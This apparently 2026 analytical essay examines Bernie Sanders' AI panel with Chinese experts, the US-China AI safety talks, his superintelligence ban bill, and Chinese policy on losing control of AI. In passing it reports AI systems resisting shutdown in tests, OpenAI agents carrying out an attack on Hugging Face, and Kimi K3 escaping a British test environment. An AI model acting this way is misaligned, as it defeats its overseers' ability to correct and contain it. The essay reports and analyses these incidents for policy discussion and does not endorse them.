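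This works if officials are almost certain that control will fail. If they only think it might, each government's best choice depends on what the other does. Here is a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose a government gives a score of 0 to a world without superintelligence, +10 to building it first and keeping control, −10 to a rival doing so, and −100 to anyone losing control. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 50%, and that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The government's average scores are then:

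| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −55 |
| We race | −45 | −50 |

The −45, for instance, is half of −100 plus half of +10. If the rival stops, stopping is clearly better. But if the rival races, a disaster is just as likely whether or not we join in, and racing at least gives us a chance of winning. So a government with these scores will stop only if it is fairly sure that the other will too. This holds for any chance of disaster from about 9% up to just under 100%. A two-sided race would probably be hastier and more dangerous than a one-sided one, which would be a reason to slow down even alone, but a government that fears a disaster still needs to know what its rival is doing.

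The Cold War powers had the same problem and dealt with it through inspections. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 allowed inspectors from each side to visit the other's missile sites. Nobody on the panel explained how to do this for AI. Models are harder to track than missiles because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centers, which are easier to find, but inspectors would still have to work out what the chips inside were doing.

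In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

The panel also didn't discuss leaks, which are more of a problem for safe zones than for a treaty because safety research can reveal how to make AI more capable. To test whether a model can hack a bank, for example, researchers need to know a lot about hacking banks. The Trump administration had a particular reason to worry about leaks. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

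Xue's list of subjects suggests a partial answer: the two countries could start with emergency protocols, which give away almost nothing. A shared standard gives away a little, and shared technology may give away a lot. Talks can also be useful to a country that distrusts the other. Former American officials argued that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

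Krueger thought the main obstacle was simply "a lack of interest and a lack of will". He doubted that the US government had ever told China that AI could kill everyone and that the two countries needed to stop it together. The talks since then haven't tested his view because, as far as public statements show, the US has asked China for warnings about incidents but hasn't asked for a halt.

### The talks since April

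Sanders said at the panel that he had read in the paper "last week" about AI being on the summit agenda. According to Pekingnology, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following Wednesday that the two governments were still considering whether to include it. The idea therefore came before the panel, though the governments may not have decided until afterwards.

Sanders tried to influence the summit anyway. In a statement on 11 May, his office cited the panel's warning that the world was unprepared, and asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior, to ensure that models are safe and effective, and to make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. The first request resembles Xue's safe zones. The treaty goes well beyond anything Xue proposed on the panel.

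In Beijing that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but not to a treaty. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue were.

The talks planned for mid-September took place on Sunday 20 September in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, though some reports shortened the ministry's description to the first AI dialogue.

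The main result was an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Beijing accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details.

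According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't necessarily reflect Sanders' influence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term, although Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence". The dialogue is about AI in general, and nothing in the announcements suggests that either country is considering a ban.

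But on the morning of the summit talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but Xi's at least implies that someone has to act to keep AI under control.

If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese company, a quick message from Washington through an incident channel, explaining that the attack came from runaway software and not from the American government, could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The channel therefore depends on companies noticing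 incidents quickly and reporting them to their government.

In mid-November, with the next round of talks still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Starting anyway has some value. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency.

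On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet described the talks rather differently. Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That would bring the dialogue close to Xue's shared safety standards. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce", as IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported.

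Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the result closest to Zeng's demand, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

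This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it may be a weaker commitment. A person can be "involved" in a decision without making it, and Bessent limited the agreement to "major" military actions without defining them. He gave only the American account, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

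Bessent had attacked Sanders in April for inviting the two Chinese scholars, but his defense of the agreement was very close to Xue's argument for safe zones. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, but that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". This doesn't mean he got the argument from Xue, since negotiators have long separated subjects in this way. The rivalry continued alongside the agreement. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

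### Sanders' bill

On 3 September, Sanders turned from a treaty to legislation, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and said it was unclear how much support the bill would get because he hadn't yet released the full text.

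The bill's international clause would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. This combines Xue's approach, an agreement that would need China's consent, with Washington's usual one, export controls that hold China back without it. Loosening the controls on chips was one of Xi's main requests in September. A future president could follow the clause without negotiating with Beijing.

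Any agreement would also have to define the systems it covers. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would ban systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and those with dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. Some existing models have resisted shutdown in tests, so negotiators would have to decide whether the agreement was about a future technology or products already on sale.

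The ban and the pause would apply to American developers whether or not any other country had agreed to stop. In the example above, a government is worst off when it stops and its rival keeps racing. Sanders could reply that a country that has stopped is in a much better position to ask others to do the same, and that the United States, which has many of the leading companies, would slow the whole race by leaving it. That reply is weaker if Chinese developers can reach superintelligence without American ones to follow.

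## How did American politicians and media respond to their presence?

American critics mostly attacked Sanders for inviting Xue and Zeng, and paid little attention to what the two men said. Before the panel, critics could only judge the invitation, but most kept focusing on it after the recording was online. Some of their objections were reasonable, especially the worry about slowing down American AI alone. But several critics also claimed that the two men had given advice they never gave. News reports were friendlier, though they quoted Tegmark far more than Zeng and left out almost everything about Chinese regulation.

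### Before the panel

In the best-known attack, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to getting economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* quotes that part at length. Bessent's main argument, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, was that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

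Two days before the panel, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". His example of how Beijing treats AI was its recent decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore. Beijing had also kept the founders from leaving China during its review. Fox News reported Harrigan's criticism along with a milder objection from Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Sobolik thought Sanders' concerns were overstated but respected them. He wanted Americans to discuss AI's effects on children, communities and jobs, but not to "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party".

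In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Stoll also reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. Lonsdale seems to have meant the American left in general, not this event.

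Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, made the harshest remarks, calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". Crooks and Liars (2026), a liberal blog, reproduced a clip of the remarks that a journalist had posted at 8:23 a.m. on 29 April, more than ten hours before the panel began. Crawford talked about Sanders' past trip to the Soviet Union and supposed love of Chinese communism, but the quoted remarks don't mention Xue or Zeng.

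Both conservative outlets also got the guests' names wrong. Fox News treated their given names as surnames, calling Xue "Lan" and Zeng "Yi", and in one sentence apparently referred to Zeng as "Li". Stoll also called Zeng "Yi".

### The Washington Post and the United Nations

After the panel, the *Washington Post* published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to Pekingnology, the editorial said that Zeng and Xue "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails".

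The transcript offers little support for the editorial's description. Xue mentioned the UN's efforts only as part of a fragmented response to AI, and he talked about "major AI countries" designing the guardrails. Zeng brought up the UN only to recall his 2023 briefing to the Security Council. He asked for a UN framework in that briefing, so the editorial fits his earlier views better than his remarks to Sanders. An opponent of cooperation with Beijing had more reason to dispute Xue's proposal for joint safety standards.

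After an earlier *Washington Post* editorial on AI called one of his proposals "Bernie Sanders' worst idea yet", Sanders replied that Jeff Bezos owned the paper and was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, Common Dreams reported. Sanders' critics likewise pointed to who employs Xue and Zeng. It is fair to point out a conflict of interest, but in neither case does it show that the argument is wrong.

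### From the panel to the Justice Department

The most detailed attack came on 18 May in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and had worked for Riot Platforms, an AI infrastructure company. Lyman called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" against American data centers. He blamed Chinese and Russian state media, several foreign billionaires, and nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai.

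Lyman's evidence about the two guests, apart from their official posts, is that Chinese state media often feature them. Zeng wrote an article for China Daily in 2022 that used one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans, and China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. These appearances are useful for judging the guests' independence, but they don't show that Singham, the billionaires or the Chinese government were involved in arranging the panel.

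Lyman also got the panel wrong. He wrote that Sanders had invited the two men to advise the United States "on slowing its own AI buildout", but neither of them mentioned data centers or asked America to build less. He said that Xue used the panel to repeat an attack on American export controls that he had made in an interview with CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. Xue said nothing about export controls or chips that evening. Lyman put the interview less than three months before the panel, but the date he gives, 20 February 2025, is fourteen months before it.

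The timing also suggests that the panel didn't matter much to the fight over data centers, since Sanders's data center bill and the fall in public support both came before Xue and Zeng spoke. Sanders announced the bill in March. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in an April 2026 poll that Lyman himself cites.

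Republicans in Congress took up Lyman's report anyway. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate foreign influence on the data center debate. Cotton (2026) cited the report and called two of Sanders' four panelists "Chinese government affiliates". The description is reasonable, since both advise the Chinese government, but Cotton neither named nor quoted them. He mentioned the panel directly after foreign donations to American activist groups without showing any connection between the two. He acknowledged that nobody in the network had faced charges under the law that requires agents of foreign interests to register.

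Three House Republicans also wrote to the FBI about foreign influence and asked for a briefing by 18 June. They relied partly on Lyman's report, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. So within two months of the panel, its discussion of human extinction was being used as evidence in an argument about data centers.

The critics are right that some covert Chinese influence exists. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on users in China who generated social media comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Domino Theory reported that Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought Chinese state media were probably using complaints Americans already had. It also described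 an opposing campaign, in which a nonprofit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir pays influencers to promote AI and stoke fears about China.

### Advisers to a rival government

Most of these attacks are based on the objection that Xue and Zeng work for a rival state. Both advise the Chinese government, and Sanders didn't hide this. He answered the objection in an interview on CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026), two days before the panel. "We're not asking the Chinese to help us run the economy", he said. He wanted Chinese scientists who shared their American colleagues' concerns to start talking about those concerns.

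Xue and Zeng hold posts in China, which is a good reason to check what they said. Krueger, who works in Canada and has no Chinese post to protect, backed Zeng's warnings about superintelligence, but nobody outside China vouched for Xue's account of Chinese regulation.

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the invitation "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*. Stoll similarly linked Tsinghua to the Chinese military and cyber-espionage. These are serious concerns about sharing technology, but they have little to do with a public video call in which the guests learned nothing they couldn't have found online.

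### Giving them a platform

Joe Grogan, a former Trump adviser, reported another objection in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026): the guests' presence "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". Grogan called them "two top Chinese AI officials", which exaggerates their power, and quoted neither.

Sanders' main reply was that if Trump and Xi could meet, scientists could too. The comparison is imperfect because a president meets a rival to bargain, while Sanders was giving his guests an audience. But the panel was a discussion that made no decisions and committed the United States to nothing, so Harrigan's description of a "seat at the table to help decide" policy was inaccurate.

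The objection is stronger as a criticism of the questions. Sanders asked Xue what China does to regulate AI and moved on without asking about censorship or surveillance. Jack Butler, in a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), wrote that China uses its most advanced technology to repress minorities and monitor everyone else. A commenter on Pekingnology's transcript regretted that nobody had asked about political elites using AI to make their rule permanent. One question about this would have made the panel more useful and harder to attack. It might also have put the guests in a difficult position at home, which may be why a polite host would avoid it.

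### Slowing only the American side

Many critics feared that talk of AI's dangers would hold America back while China kept going. Kaitlan Collins raised a similar concern with Sanders on CNN, pointing out that Xi was not calling for a moratorium on AI. Sanders replied that the moratorium and the existential threat were "two different issues", and then talked about unemployment. The distinction was fair with regard to the panel, but it didn't answer her question about the moratorium.

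Tegmark and Krueger called for American regulation. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards, as restaurants and drug companies do, and Krueger wanted to slow down. Neither Chinese guest recommended an American law. Stoll had described Zeng as an advocate of "scaling back AI", but Zeng told the panel, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI". He also said that "we should stop superintelligence", a halt that would apply to Chinese companies too.

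The critics missed a quotation that would have supported their case better. Xue praised China's system of rules for letting development continue, saying it "has been able to support China's AI advancement". Someone who worries that China will not slow down could reasonably take this as confirmation. Lyman quoted two other phrases of Xue's but not this one.

Critics also used remarks by Democrats that were about a data center moratorium bill rather than the guests. Senator Mark Warner attacked the bill in late March, a month before the panel, according to excerpts from *The Hill* in Progressive Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and both Fox News and Lyman used his remarks. Lyman also quoted Senator John Fetterman's phrase "China First", which was about the bill too. Democrats who opposed the bill did not necessarily object to inviting two Chinese professors.

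### Who should set the standards

The guests did disagree with the administration about standards. Bessent wanted American standards, while Xue wanted joint ones. Stoll reported an argument for Bessent's view from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who says that if China wins, other countries will build on Chinese models that enforce censorship and rewrite history.

That is a good reason to want American models to succeed, but an American safety standard still wouldn't be binding in China, and Beijing is more likely to enforce one it helped write. Even Lyman accepted that the two countries might one day have to negotiate over safe AI. In September Bessent himself led talks with China on the subject.

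Butler rejected cooperation more firmly. He accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to limit nuclear weapons "to some extent", but said that the Soviets often broke agreements and that only American strength made them comply. If he is right, that supports strict inspections and a strong negotiating position more clearly than it supports refusing to talk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took roughly that position. He called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary and told Axios that the government should talk to China "from a position of strength".

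### Other reactions

Some critics objected to the panel's subject rather than the nationality of its guests. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI, devoted an episode to the panel, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). In the episode's description, they call the panel the latest stop on Sanders' "descent into doomerism" and name Tegmark and "other x-riskers".

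Sanders' supporters mostly defended him and his cause, and said less about the two Chinese guests. In *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, Krueger praised him as a politician of principle for speaking openly about human extinction. A later opinion piece on Common Dreams credited Sanders with bringing the issue into progressive politics and with calling for dialogue and common safety standards while much of Washington talked about an arms race. Responsible Statecraft mentioned some prominent people on the right who shared his worry about AI, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and two Republican senators who had proposed restrictions on AI in fields such as medicine and banking. It did not report that any of them supported inviting the Chinese guests.

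### What reached the public

Pekingnology printed everything Xue and Zeng said, ahead of the full transcript. People who relied on shorter news reports got much less. This table gives the approximate number of words from the panel that three outlets quoted directly:

| Outlet | Tegmark | Krueger | Xue | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 65 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Responsible Statecraft | 0 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
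| Broadband Breakfast | 60 | 2 | 13 | 4 |

Zeng spoke for longer than Xue, but Broadband Breakfast was the only one of the three outlets to mention him. It quoted four of his words, "AI is a mirror", and summarized his warning that people overestimate what AI understands. The excerpts from *The Hill* in Progressive Review quote Tegmark comparing humanity to the Neanderthals, but don't quote either of the Chinese guests.

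Nationality is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Axios also left out Krueger. Tegmark talked about zoos and sandwich shops, which fit easily into a news story. Zeng's points about Gödel and Wang Yangming need a lot of explaining, and his spoken English is sometimes hard to follow.

Xue fared better in the press because he disagreed with Washington in a single sentence. Axios quoted his remark about the "inaccurate narrative" of a race and his call for "safe zones". Broadband Breakfast also reported his remark about the race, along with his complaint about fragmented international efforts and his worry about the AI divide. Responsible Statecraft quoted only three of his words, "not very effective", and said he was talking about existential risks and rapid job loss, neither of which he had mentioned. It also called him "an AI professor", although his field is public policy. Domino Theory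 made a smaller mistake by placing both men "on stage" with Sanders when they were in China.

Domino Theory cites a poll in which about 30% of Democrats, roughly half of Republicans and 77% of tech founders wanted America to speed up AI innovation as much as possible. That suggests Sanders had a more receptive audience among Democrats. But the poll didn't cover the panel or cooperation with China, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

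The three news reports in the table also left out Zeng's demand that people keep control of nuclear weapons and everything the two men said about Chinese regulation. Axios and Broadband Breakfast both quoted Tegmark objecting angrily to the idea that America must allow harmful AI products for children "because China". Neither reported Zeng's statement a few minutes later that China had just issued rules restricting such products.

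## Did they speak for China?

Many of the American critics assumed that Xue and Zeng spoke for Beijing. Xue's views were close to the government's on most subjects, but Zeng's fears about superintelligence went well beyond anything Chinese leaders have said in public. Both men had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which Beijing has not endorsed. Some of China's best-known scientists share their alarm, but Chinese policymakers and companies care more about growth, and the Chinese public seems unusually optimistic about AI.

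### What the government has said about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control of AI well before the panel. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework raised the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come before this. According to a later commentary on the internet regulator's website, the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the focus on keeping AI under human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. Chinese government guidance therefore already covered the subject that Sanders found missing from the Senate, although companies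 did not have to follow it.

In the third version, from September 2026, TC260 calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development". It also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

Xi Jinping also put growth first when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) makes four points, the first about using AI for economic development and the second about keeping it "always under human control". Near the end, Xi asks for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believed this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

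Some of Xi's speech resembles what Xue had told Sanders eleven weeks earlier. Xi wanted countries to coordinate their technical standards and narrow the AI divide, and the English text includes the phrase "adaptive governance". But Xue had asked China and the United States to work together to help poorer countries, while Xi announced Chinese programs, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Xi also attacked the "overstretching" of national security, which Fortune (2026) connected with American restrictions on technology exports.

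It's less clear what Xi means by control. Arcesati pointed out that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to extend it to preserving human judgment and power in general. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) described another worry, that chatbots could weaken the Party's hold on society. A leader can want AI under human control for all these reasons, and only some of them concern the extinction that Zeng and Krueger discussed.

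Officials also worry about American AI in particular. In a September article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Hengesbaugh analyzed the article in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* and argued that both countries have reasons to want stronger AI governance. Chen's warning could equally persuade Beijing to build stronger models of its own.

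### Has Beijing ever endorsed a halt to superintelligence?

The Chinese government has made no known statement in favor of a halt. Xi didn't mention one in his speech, and he said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

The Chinese government came closest to answering the question in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

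Guo's words don't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal that bound both countries equally, even though they sound like a refusal. Amodei had attached the slowdown to a request Beijing was certain to reject. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry's reply as an answer to that part of the essay.

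Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability". If he is right, China would at least want to help write the terms of any pause.

A prohibition limited to superintelligence might harm Beijing's interests less than a general slowdown. Much of the growth Beijing hopes for would come from putting AI into factories, robots and services, which the 2025 statement would not restrict. But a government that suspects the United States of trying to hold it back would probably distrust any definition of superintelligence that Americans wrote.

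The table sets the two men's positions, at the panel and elsewhere, beside the government's.

| Subject | Xue | Zeng | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI | People must keep ultimate control | Nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence safe | AI must always stay under human control |
| A halt to superintelligence | Signed a call for one, but hasn't pressed for it in his main public remarks since April | Wants one until it is safe | Has not endorsed one |
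| What AI should become | A powerful partner | An altruistic member of a "symbiotic society" | A "trusted tool" |
| Poorer countries | China and the United States should help them together | Made no proposal at the panel | Offers its own programs and a new organization |

Zeng is furthest from the official position. Xi wants AI to be a tool, but Zeng told Sanders that the world was not ready to welcome superintelligence "as a tool that is controllable", and he hopes eventually for an AI with its own moral intuition.

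### Why Beijing backs its safety experts

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the government supported CnAISDA, the association Xue and Zeng helped build, mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They thought the experts' own concern was "authentic" but described it as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Their main reason was that the association represented China abroad but placed no new safety requirements on Chinese developers. They suggested watching whether top leaders took up the subject and whether concrete commitments followed.

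The leaders have since taken it up. Xi had already warned about loss of control in January 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, although he was discussing future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in DigiChina that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Both events were mainly for a domestic audience, so a wish to impress foreigners can't fully explain what he said.

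Concrete commitments have come more slowly. In April 2025, the Politburo called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi asked for almost exactly the same systems in July 2026, and TC260 repeated the request in September. Chinese leaders have evidently kept the subject in mind for well over a year, but much of what they asked for was still unfinished by then. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific, stating that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

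Lu offered an explanation that fits both the stronger language and the slow action. When Chinese models were far behind, officials in China saw the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, officials have more reason to worry, and they need to show other countries that China can lead responsibly. Lu would not say whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

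The new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is evidence for the finding about global participation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That would shift influence from the safety experts to an organization whose members mostly want access to AI. The replacement was not complete by July 2026, when CnAISDA was still holding international workshops.

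Beijing also has selfish reasons to care about safety. Singer and colleagues argued that a dangerous Chinese model would trouble Chinese leaders more than a foreign one that few citizens can use, and that a major accident could quickly turn their attention from innovation to risk. Similarly, The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reported that regulators slowed approval of self-driving systems after three students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. This is encouraging for AI whose failures people can repair.

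Singer and colleagues still seem right about why Beijing wanted a safety association in 2025. China's leaders now seem more worried about AI risk for their own reasons than they did then, but they have not let that worry displace growth as a priority.

### Scientists and companies

Andrew Yao, whom Sanders quoted in his opening speech, has used stronger language than either Chinese guest. At the World AI Conference in 2024, an official event in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to "create a new species" far more powerful than themselves. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

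Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo among the Chinese scientists most vocal about AI safety. Huang and Zhou led the main state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and both were original members of the national expert committee. Counting Xue and Zeng, four of the committee's first seven members have spoken publicly about AI safety. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering holds a view close to Zeng's. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said large models "lack genuine perception" and rely on statistics to produce the most probable output.

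None of these people is a dissident or an outsider, so Xue and Zeng can fairly claim to represent a serious body of opinion in Chinese science. Chinese researchers have also done technical work on AI risk, including SALAD-Bench, which tests whether language models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Chinese experts who worry about AI don't always want the same remedies as Western ones. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who helped launch CnAISDA, has argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are safer than closed ones because more people can find their faults. Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu's argument is reasonable, but it also suits Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models.

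The companies themselves have sent mixed signals. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the first version of the Chinese safety commitments. Thorbecke points to a DeepSeek paper in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

But Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, but acknowledged the need for balance. That is a poor reason to hurry towards a danger, though he may be right that people don't take one seriously until they have seen it. Chinese developers also no longer need to speed up to see it, since Kimi K3 had already got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

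Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many people in the West realize. They miss it partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned this work, so an American who relied on their account of Chinese AI would have missed it too.

### The public

Chinese people are probably less frightened of AI than Xue and Zeng are. In a speech at Tsinghua that Pekingnology translated, Xue said international surveys had found relatively positive attitudes toward AI in China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. He also cited a national survey of scientific literacy but gave no percentages. It found that people with more education knew more about AI and viewed it more positively, and that older people were less familiar with it but still optimistic.

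Other evidence supports this. Thorbecke mentions a short-lived craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent, which many Chinese people without technical training were willing to try. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xue found the crowds much larger than he had expected, and his students told him tickets were almost impossible to get.

None of this shows that the Chinese public would oppose a ban on superintelligence. People can like a translation app or a robot and still not want anyone to build a machine that could overpower them. The surveys Xue described are not comparable to the American poll Tegmark cited, because they are about AI in general and the poll was specifically about superintelligence. State control of the media may also affect what Chinese people hear about the dangers.

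Xue has his own explanation for the difference between China and the West. He told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Europe and the United States remember the pain of earlier industrial revolutions because they went through them first, while the same technologies were mature by the time they reached China. This is plausible, though hard to test. But Xue added that China is now in the leading group and has to find its own way forward. By his own argument, then, Chinese optimism comes from getting technologies after they had matured, which China can no longer count on.

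### What Xue said at home

The *People's Daily* interview, published at the end of July 2026, is the best available check on whether Xue says the same things in China as in Washington. In Pekingnology's translation, he divides AI's risks into misuse, loss of control, and gradual effects on society. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one" and says that both it and misuse have already begun to appear. This warning is clearer than anything he told Sanders, and he gave it to the Party's own newspaper, so he was not simply telling a worried American audience what it wanted to hear.

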